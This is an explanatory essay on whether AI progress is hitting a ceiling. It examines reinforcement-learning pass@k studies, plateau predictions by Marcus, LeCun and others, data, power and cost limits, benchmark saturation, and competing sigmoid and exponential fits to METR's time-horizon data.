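Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this reversal in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they compared models before and after reinforcement learning, testing them on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The starting models were base models, except in the programming and image tests, where they had already had some fine-tuning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and usually moved ahead. The next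 table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, at different points in its training, on mathematics problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition at least once, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and that the base model's abilities set the upper bound on the trained model's.

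A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is unlikely to succeed because a program must pass every test.

If the base model sets a ceiling, these trained models were far below it. After 450 training steps, the model solved 28% of the test problems in one attempt, while the base model could solve 69% when given 256 attempts. A better method might close that gap of about 41 points without adding any new abilities. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. This helps a weaker model catch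 up, but it requires a stronger model to learn from.

A later study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reports the same effect on easier material. It examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on them was 23.5% per attempt, so they were not at the edge of its ability. The study also reports that short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

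### Problems the base model never solved

The runs in the table above were short, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model solve problems its base model could not. In a 2025 project called ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. They reported that it found solutions the base model could not, particularly on puzzles where the base model did badly. Because they trained on a wide mixture of tasks, it is hard to tell what the model learned from each one.

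Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, designed a cleaner test. They turned a 2010 video game, in which players build factories that sort robots, into a new programming language, so no model could have seen solutions. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. Zero successes in 12,800 attempts implies an average success rate below about 0.03%.

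Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because it learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, and every attempt failed equally. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed, but this alone also stalled, with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 further steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

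A curve fitted during those 450 steps would have had an asymptote close to zero. The jump resembles grokking in small networks, though the evidence comes from a single family of artificial puzzles. On a separate set of programming tasks, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills, but mostly failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

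Results from 2026 suggest that both camps were right about some tasks, because reinforcement learning can either widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. On most tests, especially in mathematics, training raised the one-attempt score but lowered the score at 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the one-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contests, adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change.

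They also compared the methods the models used on 240 questions, with 16 answers from each model per question. The trained model used an average of 2.7 methods per question, down from the base model's 3.2, yet 12.7% of its answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Those methods may already have been available to the base model, since a method it uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that changing only how often a network uses its existing methods can widen or narrow the range of problems it solves.

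Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues accept that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Every ability is "already in" the base model in that sense, so the claim that an ability was already there is informative only for a stated number of attempts. For a user, a rise from one success in 10,000 attempts to nearly certain success is a new ability.

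### Better base models, higher ceilings

Even if reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model learned in pre-training, the ceiling moves when pre-training improves. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, where they could control all the training data and check every move. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles.

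Models with a lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and at the highest compute, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by puzzle score. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. At 20 million parameters, the only size with enough data to fit a full sigmoid, the fitted ceiling also correlated with pre-training loss. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern in its scores and rate of improvement.

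The chess models also show why pass@k can stay flat while a model is learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves that were likely from the start. In the larger models, these gains and losses left the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts nearly unchanged, and more pre-training often raised that share further than using the same compute for reinforcement learning.

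## Plateau claims and what released systems did next

A flattening reinforcement learning curve applies only to one training recipe, which a developer can change. Since 2022, several well-known researchers have publicly made the much broader prediction that AI as a whole will plateau. Some expected models to stop gaining abilities, while others expected only that one input, usually more text or larger pre-training runs, would stop producing improvements. A later model with new abilities refutes the first claim, but it refutes the second only if more of that input produced the improvement.

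### Marcus's wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He pointed out that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, and that predicting words well is not the same as understanding them. He also thought the field might already be near diminishing returns, because models larger than GPT-3 had shown weaker gains in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, in which programs manipulate explicit rules and variables.

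He soon turned out to be wrong about reasoning, at least as exams measure it. DeepMind's Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, had scored 60% on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 86% a year after his article. He was closer to right about truthfulness. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding common misconceptions, and the large improvement came from later training on human feedback. In 2025 OpenAI's largest model still gave false answers to 37% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

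Marcus has since argued that models that write and run code vindicate his case for symbolic methods. Many current systems do work this way, but his argument makes his claim of a wall hard to test, because he can count a success with such tools as support for his view.

Later in 2022 he made predictions that are easier to check, including that no AI in 2029 would be able to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. If the proof holds up, it is a much greater achievement than translating an existing one, but a single success does not show that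 a model can translate any proof it is given.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, believes that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irretrievably off course, independently of the others, then an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

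(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded in 2023 that fixing this would require a major redesign.

The formula is right if a model never recovers from a mistake. If a model notices and repairs 90% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of a correct answer rises to 37%. If it repairs 99% of them, the chance is 90%. Reasoning models often correct their earlier work, and in Khatri's experiments a model allowed to write more than twice as many tokens eventually solved more problems. This argument for a ceiling has failed, even though the models still generate one token at a time.

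LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. In a 2024 interview he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 20 megabytes of visual data a second, or about 10^15 bytes in total. A language model trained on 10^13 tokens, at two bytes each, receives about a fiftieth as much. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because one moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next, so most of those bytes add little.

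LeCun had been more specific in 2022. He thought no text explained that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Ordinary chatbots now answer such questions easily. His broader view, that a machine needs to learn from video or physical experience to match human intelligence, is harder to judge from the record of language models, because their success in mathematics is not evidence about what a robot could do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

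### The disappointing runs of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that month that Google and Anthropic were also getting smaller gains than they had hoped. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that month that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

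Sutskever explained his reasoning at a conference a month later. He said that computing power was still growing but the supply of data was not, because "we have but one internet", so pre-training as the field knew it would end. He named agents, synthetic data and more computation per answer as possible replacements, and he still expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

One week after Sutskever's talk, OpenAI announced results from o3, a reasoning model. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a solver can infer a new rule from a few examples, GPT-4o had scored about 5%. A version of o3 trained on the benchmark's public training puzzles scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Anyone who took the press reports to mean that abilities had stopped growing would have been wrong within about six weeks. This doesn't contradict Sutskever's remark about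 pre-training, since the improvement came mostly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that it had used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
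| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 62.5% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| A 2024 mathematics competition (AIME) | 9% | 37% | 87% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three tests and showed far more factual knowledge than either of the other models. But the small reasoning model did much better in mathematics than GPT-4.5, which cost much more to run, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within five months. More pre-training still added knowledge and, as OpenAI's figures show, lowered the loss, but in 2025 it was an expensive way to improve reasoning.

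GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Marcus called it overhyped and underwhelming, and the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI did not get much better. Anyone who assumed that GPT-5 was trained with another tenfold increase in compute could have taken it as evidence that scaling had failed.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. OpenAI had found that extra reinforcement learning brought larger gains for the money than extra pre-training, and Epoch thinks the company chose to do more of it on a smaller model instead of waiting to build a larger one. GPT-5 still scored about 86% on GPQA, compared with 71% for GPT-4.5, and OpenAI charged programmers a sixtieth as much per input token. If Epoch's estimate is right,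 GPT-5 can't show what happens when developers keep increasing training compute.

Epoch expected this saving to be temporary, probably because reinforcement learning can scale up quickly only while it uses much less compute than pre-training. According to DeepSeek's figures, reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 3.75% as much compute as pre-training. A tenfold increase would bring that to 37.5%, which a developer could still manage, but a second would bring it to almost four times the compute used for pre-training. From then on, reinforcement learning compute could grow only as fast as the developer's total budget.

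### How much text is left

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch made the best-known estimate of the data limit in *Will We Run Out of Data?* Their 2022 version predicted that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 revision estimates the usable stock of public, human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). If past trends continue, developers will train on all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The dates moved later partly because researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and articles, and that models can learn from the same text several times.

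The limit also depends on the size of the model. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 300 trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. At about six operations per parameter per token, the run would take 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, or 270 times as much compute as a run of 10^26 FLOP. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, an increase of that size will take about three and a half years.

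Developers often use much more text per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. A developer using that ratio would exhaust the same 300 trillion tokens with only about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Two companies with the same text can therefore run out of it at levels of compute almost a hundred times apart.

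Developers can continue training after they run out of new text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as using new text, but the benefit of further repetition shrank towards zero. Developers can also train on text written by other models. In a 2024 study, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on the output of the one before, and the text degenerated into nonsense within a few generations. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then showed that this collapse depends on discarding the original data. Their models did not deteriorate when they added the synthetic text to the human text.

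To improve a model, rather than just avoid collapse, synthetic data needs some other source of information. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can supply it. The model writes many solutions, the checker rejects the wrong ones, and the model learns from the rest. Nobody has an equally good checker for a legal argument or a novel, which may be one reason progress has been fastest in subjects where answers are easy to verify.

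### Money and electricity

Electricity and chip production may limit training runs more tightly than data does. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch estimated how large a training run each constraint would allow by 2030. Their median estimates were 2 × 10^29 FLOP for electricity, 9 × 10^29 for chip production and 2 × 10^30 for data, counting images and video as well as text. The delay in passing signals between chips would limit runs to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. All four estimates are very uncertain, but each is more than a thousand times the size of a 10^26 FLOP run.

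AI data centres have 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity, roughly New York State's peak demand, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Developers can build more power stations, but they also need permission to build the data centres. American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*.

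Cost limits developers too. Epoch found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a $500 million run becomes a $40 billion run in five years. A few companies might afford that if AI earned enough, but after another five years a single run would cost over $3 trillion, which they could not pay.

The replacements for pre-training ease the shortage of text more than they ease these limits, because reinforcement learning, synthetic data and long chains of thought all require chips and electricity. A developer pays to train a larger model once, but pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. To gain 12 more points on ARC-AGI-1, o3 used 172 times as much computation per puzzle.

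Better methods do relieve all of these limits, and they have made that kind of performance much cheaper. In February 2026, 14 months after o3's result, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents per puzzle in tests by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. The cheaper of o3's two settings had cost about $20 per puzzle. In language modelling, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. But they attributed most of the field's total progress to the growth in compute, and some improvements in method help only large models, so progress in methods might also slow if budgets stopped growing.

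### Hooker on the slow death of scaling

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led the AI company Cohere's research lab, makes a careful case against relying on size. She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and keeps changing. Small models now often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier, as when the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. She also notes that scaling laws predict pre-training loss much better than they predict performance on actual tasks, and that many recent gains came from better data, fine-tuning and extra computation when models are used.

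Parameter counts make the gain in efficiency look larger than it was. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 trained on more than four times as much text but used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute. That is an impressive saving in less than a year, but it partly reflects a decision to put the compute into text instead of parameters.

The comparison shows that developers can get better results from the same amount of compute over time. It does not show that extra compute has stopped helping, since Meta applied Llama 3's methods to a larger model, and the 70-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion-parameter one. Hooker's claim is about the return on one input. She expects progress to continue but to come increasingly from other sources, so a more capable model in 2026 is not evidence against her claim unless its developer also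 reveals how much of the gain came from size.

### The AI100 report

Hooker was also one of the 12 experts on the panel for the 2026 report of AI100, Stanford University's five-yearly assessment of AI. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the panel, which published its report on 10 November. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel concluded scaling had driven the main advances in generative AI over the previous five years, but was "running into data and compute constraints". The panel thinks progress will now depend on better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer.

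The headline of Constantin's article, that scaling was "running out of road", is stronger than the panel's conclusion and easy to mistake for a claim about AI as a whole. Another of the panel's 12 main conclusions is that people should expect the next five years to surprise them as much as the last five did if the current pace continues. The panel also warns that its report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it. It describes a change in where progress comes from, and its main conclusions set no limit on what models will be able to do.

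In the same year, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* listed among its main findings that AI capability was not plateauing. The two reports are compatible because one is mainly about the supply of inputs and the other about test results.

The panel found that AI's effects did not yet show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". This may be its more serious warning for anyone expecting continued growth, because investors who come to agree could stop funding larger training runs while the models are still improving.

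A 2021 report, apparently the previous edition of AI100, predicted that AI would have difficulty developing common-sense reasoning. SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, an article in Vietnamese, notes that ChatGPT and similar models proved this wrong. According to the announcement on Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Wooldridge was to ask in his talk presenting the new report at Stanford why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. The 2021 panel's expertise did not prevent this mistake, which is a reason for caution about the 2026 panel's expectations as well.

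### From launch to near-perfect scores

Researchers have designed several recent benchmarks to be too hard for current models. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of ARC puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. The table gives each benchmark's best score at launch and a later score.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | Later score | Change in the test |
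| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | about 9% | 44% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tools, February 2026) | Cut from 3,000 questions to 2,500 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | below 5% | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | None |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 50 original problems, then 43 in a corrected set |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Same standard harness; 99.9% with a different one |

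The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and its earlier paper on the benchmark. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others. The 37-point difference comes from the harness, not from a better network, but the best score on the standard harness still rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months.

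Epoch replaced the original FrontierMath problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the full benchmark, as it explains in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The 5% and 97.6% scores therefore come from somewhat different tests. Correcting an answer key can raise a score, but is very unlikely to explain a rise of more than 90 points. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 corrected problems and then the last one, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

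Faulty questions can also create a false ceiling. A 2025 review by the research group FutureHouse checked chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that published evidence contradicted the official answers to about 29% of them. A model that knew the right answers would lose marks on those questions. Stanford HAI cites a review that put the share of invalid questions at 2% on one mathematics benchmark and 42% on GSM8K. If that rate applied to the whole of GSM8K, GPT-4's score of 92% would mean it matched the answer key on at least four in five of the invalid questions. Models can evidently do that, perhaps because some invalid questions are only ambiguous, or because the models have learned the test's conventions. Either way, the last few points on such a test are a poor measure of mathematical ability.

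### A scale that joins the tests together

No single benchmark covers the whole period, because models go from failing a test to mastering it in a year or two. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks, using a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model with ability C will score

σ(a · (C − D))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where σ is the sigmoid and a determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together. Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two, so the scale can continue after the old test saturates.

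This invented example, with a set to 0.2, shows why the links matter.

| Model's ability | Score on a test of difficulty 140 | Score on a test of difficulty 165 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 88% | 5% |
| 160 | 98% | 27% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 73% |

The last ten points of ability add less than two percentage points to the score on the easier test, where the curve seems to have reached a plateau, but 46 percentage points on the harder test.

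Scores on Epoch's scale rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 142.3 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). These figures come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Scores rose by an average of about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1, and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra. The late-2024 reports of a slowdown and the disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 both came during a period when Epoch found that progress was faster than before.

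The index has no natural unit, so Epoch had to choose one, and 16 points a year can't be converted into an amount of intelligence. The scale also depends on having tests that the best models still fail. If every model scored nearly 100% on every test, many different estimates of their abilities would fit the data equally well.

### Results since October 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. After two weeks, he judged in *AI #197* that the new Astra was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, and he still did most of his work with an older Claude model. One user's preference is weak evidence, but it shows that a model can score higher on an index of tests without being better for a particular person's work.

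Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks this gap is large and growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data that OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI. He finds that the models succeed at much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that at OpenAI the length of task they could complete reliably grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks need tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, and that these tend to be tidier than real work. He still calls the models impressive and does not claim that they have stopped improving. If he is right, the steep curves in mathematics and puzzles overstate the rate of progress in most jobs.

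### Two readings of the same record

People who expect continued gains can point out that every plateau in ability that critics announced between 2022 and 2025 ended within about a year, usually on the tests the critics had cited or on harder ones. People who expect a plateau can reply that the critics were often right about pre-training, which on its own brought smaller visible gains between 2023 and 2025. Developers kept improving their models by turning to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but on this view they may not find another source of progress if these methods weaken too.

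OpenAI's loss figures complicate that reply, because its base models began improving quickly again in 2026. But the company has not published how much compute it used for each model, so Hooker and a committed believer in scaling could both cite the result as support for their views.

The failed predictions are weaker evidence against a future plateau than they seem. A lasting plateau can begin only once, so if critics announce one every year, every announcement before it begins will be wrong. Until then, the record will look the same as if no plateau were coming. The failures do discredit some reasons for expecting one, such as LeCun's formula for accumulating errors. They don't rule out a forecast based on the cost of training runs, which grows 2.4-fold a year.

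The best-known successes have also made the next plateau harder to detect. GPT-6 Astra has solved every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4, so a far better model and a slightly worse one would now get almost the same score. The benchmark therefore could not show whether progress in mathematics had stopped or doubled. Only harder problems could show that, and in research mathematics these are increasingly problems whose answers nobody knows.

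## Fitting a ceiling to the trend

Forecasters can also look for a ceiling in the record of past progress. They plot models' ability against release date, fit a curve that levels off, and calculate the level it approaches. Most benchmarks are unsuitable for this because their scores can't exceed 100%, so any curve must level off there. The length of task a model can complete has no such maximum. METR has tracked this length since 2025, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from its data.

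### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

The usual formula for growth with a limit is the logistic curve:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here h is the quantity that grows, K is its ceiling and r is its initial growth rate. The inflection point, t₀, is the date when h reaches half of K and the monthly gains start to shrink. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 added to it barely matters. The formula is then approximately K · e^(r(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth.

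The proportional growth rate at any moment is r(1 − h/K). When the curve is at a thousandth of the ceiling, growth is only 0.1% slower than it was at the start, and at a tenth of the ceiling it is 10% slower. At that point the curve is also 10% lower than it would be without a ceiling.

The next table shows three hypothetical model families. All three can do 12-hour tasks today, and in each family the length of task the models could do originally doubled every four months.

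| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 12,000 hours | Ceiling of 120 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years ago | 11.3 minutes | 11.3 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| One year ago | 1.50 hours | 1.50 hours | 1.64 hours |
| Today | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| In one year | 96 hours | 95 hours | 56 hours |
| In two years | 768 hours | 722 hours | 105 hours |
| In three years | 6,144 hours | 4,066 hours | 118 hours |

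The past records differ by about 11% at most, but in three years one family will be about 50 times ahead of another. A forecaster would need measurements accurate to within a few per cent to tell the families apart today.

This problem also occurs outside AI. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found that sigmoids often fit past data very well but forecast poorly unless the data span the inflection point. They attribute this to growth-phase data containing little information about the damping term, the part of the equation that eventually stops the growth.

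### METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR makes its measurements. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest is to pick out a shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and METR took the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. It then fitted each model's results with

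probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it has an even chance of success. β determines how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Models' 80% horizons were typically about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons. With that ratio, a model like o3 would complete 80% of 22-minute tasks and 22% of eight-hour ones. This sigmoid describes one model's results on tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether progress over time will level off.

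In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main researchers warned that people overstate the precision of these measurements. The researcher also pointed out that a time horizon measures how long a task would take a human, not how long a model can work independently.

Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days). If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Kwa and colleagues did not include a ceiling in this projection. They note in an appendix that the early part of a logistic curve looks very similar to an exponential. Without evidence that the trend is levelling off, they consider it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

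The interval shows how much slowing could go undetected. If horizons originally doubled every 207 days and the newest model were at a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time would now be 230 days, which is inside the interval. One doubling earlier, the slowdown would have been only about 5%, so most of the older models would show hardly any sign of it.

Individual horizons are much less certain than the doubling time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. A ceiling of 120 hours would have lowered its true horizon from 13.3 hours to 12. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend because the errors tend to affect all the models in the same direction. If the sampled tasks are unusually easy, for example, every model's horizon will be too long.

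Outside reanalyses support this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates a faster doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. A ceiling ten times higher than today's models would have lengthened the doubling time from 4.3 months to only 4.8, which is within that interval, so this narrower estimate could not rule out such a ceiling either.

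### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted a sigmoid to their horizons:

h = γ · σ(δ₁ · d + δ₂)

d is a model's release date, and γ is the ceiling. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper.

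They also fitted a more detailed model, which separates the abilities of the base model from the effect of training it to reason:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow a separate sigmoid, and the reasoning term is zero for models that do not reason. The base sigmoid reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning sigmoid was projected to reach its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early exponential growth, and reasoning kept the total rising after those gains slowed.

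The single sigmoid fitted the data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. The more detailed model's error was 204. But these errors are calculated on a linear scale, where the longest horizons dominate the total. A 10% error on o3's horizon is 11 minutes, or 121 when squared, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold is an error of only 3.3 minutes, or 11 when squared. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where equal percentage errors count equally, so its curve was not designed to minimise the errors being compared.

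Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that they measured the errors on the same data they used for fitting, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. Only three of the 15 AI models came out after the supposed inflection in June 2025, so the evidence for a bend is very thin. The reasoning inflection was later than all the data, and Sandberg and colleagues found sigmoid forecasts unreliable in that situation.

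Epoch AI used a fairer test, comparing how well different curves predicted data left out of the fit. Three of its four measures of progress, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. A single logistic curve cannot produce this pattern, because its proportional growth rate falls from the start.

### The ceiling it implied

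Ge and colleagues do not state a value for γ in their text, but the inflection date allows a rough estimate. At the inflection, σ is one half, so the ceiling is twice the curve's value on that date. The horizon closest to that date in the METR paper is o3's 110 minutes, from seven weeks earlier. Doubling that gives 220 minutes, but the curve was still rising in those weeks, so about four hours is a reasonable estimate of the ceiling.

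Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the newest model in the fit and has a horizon of 4.9 hours in Metavert's data. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, later added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at least four times the estimated ceiling.

Part of the difference comes from a change in the tests. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. Raising the four-hour ceiling by 55% gives about six hours, which is inside the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos is harder to reconcile with a six-hour ceiling, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

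The later results also exceeded METR's original trend. If o3's 110 minutes had doubled every 207 days, as in that trend, it would have reached about five hours by the time Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Doubling every 109 days, METR's estimate for models since 2024 on the old tasks, would have brought it to about 12 hours. So the slower exponential and the sigmoid both underestimated the next year's progress, and the faster exponential was close.

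Between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled from 5.9 to 12 hours, but the 80% horizon rose only from 66 to 70 minutes. The interval for the 70-minute estimate runs from 27 to 170 minutes, so the apparent plateau in the 80% horizon could easily be noise.

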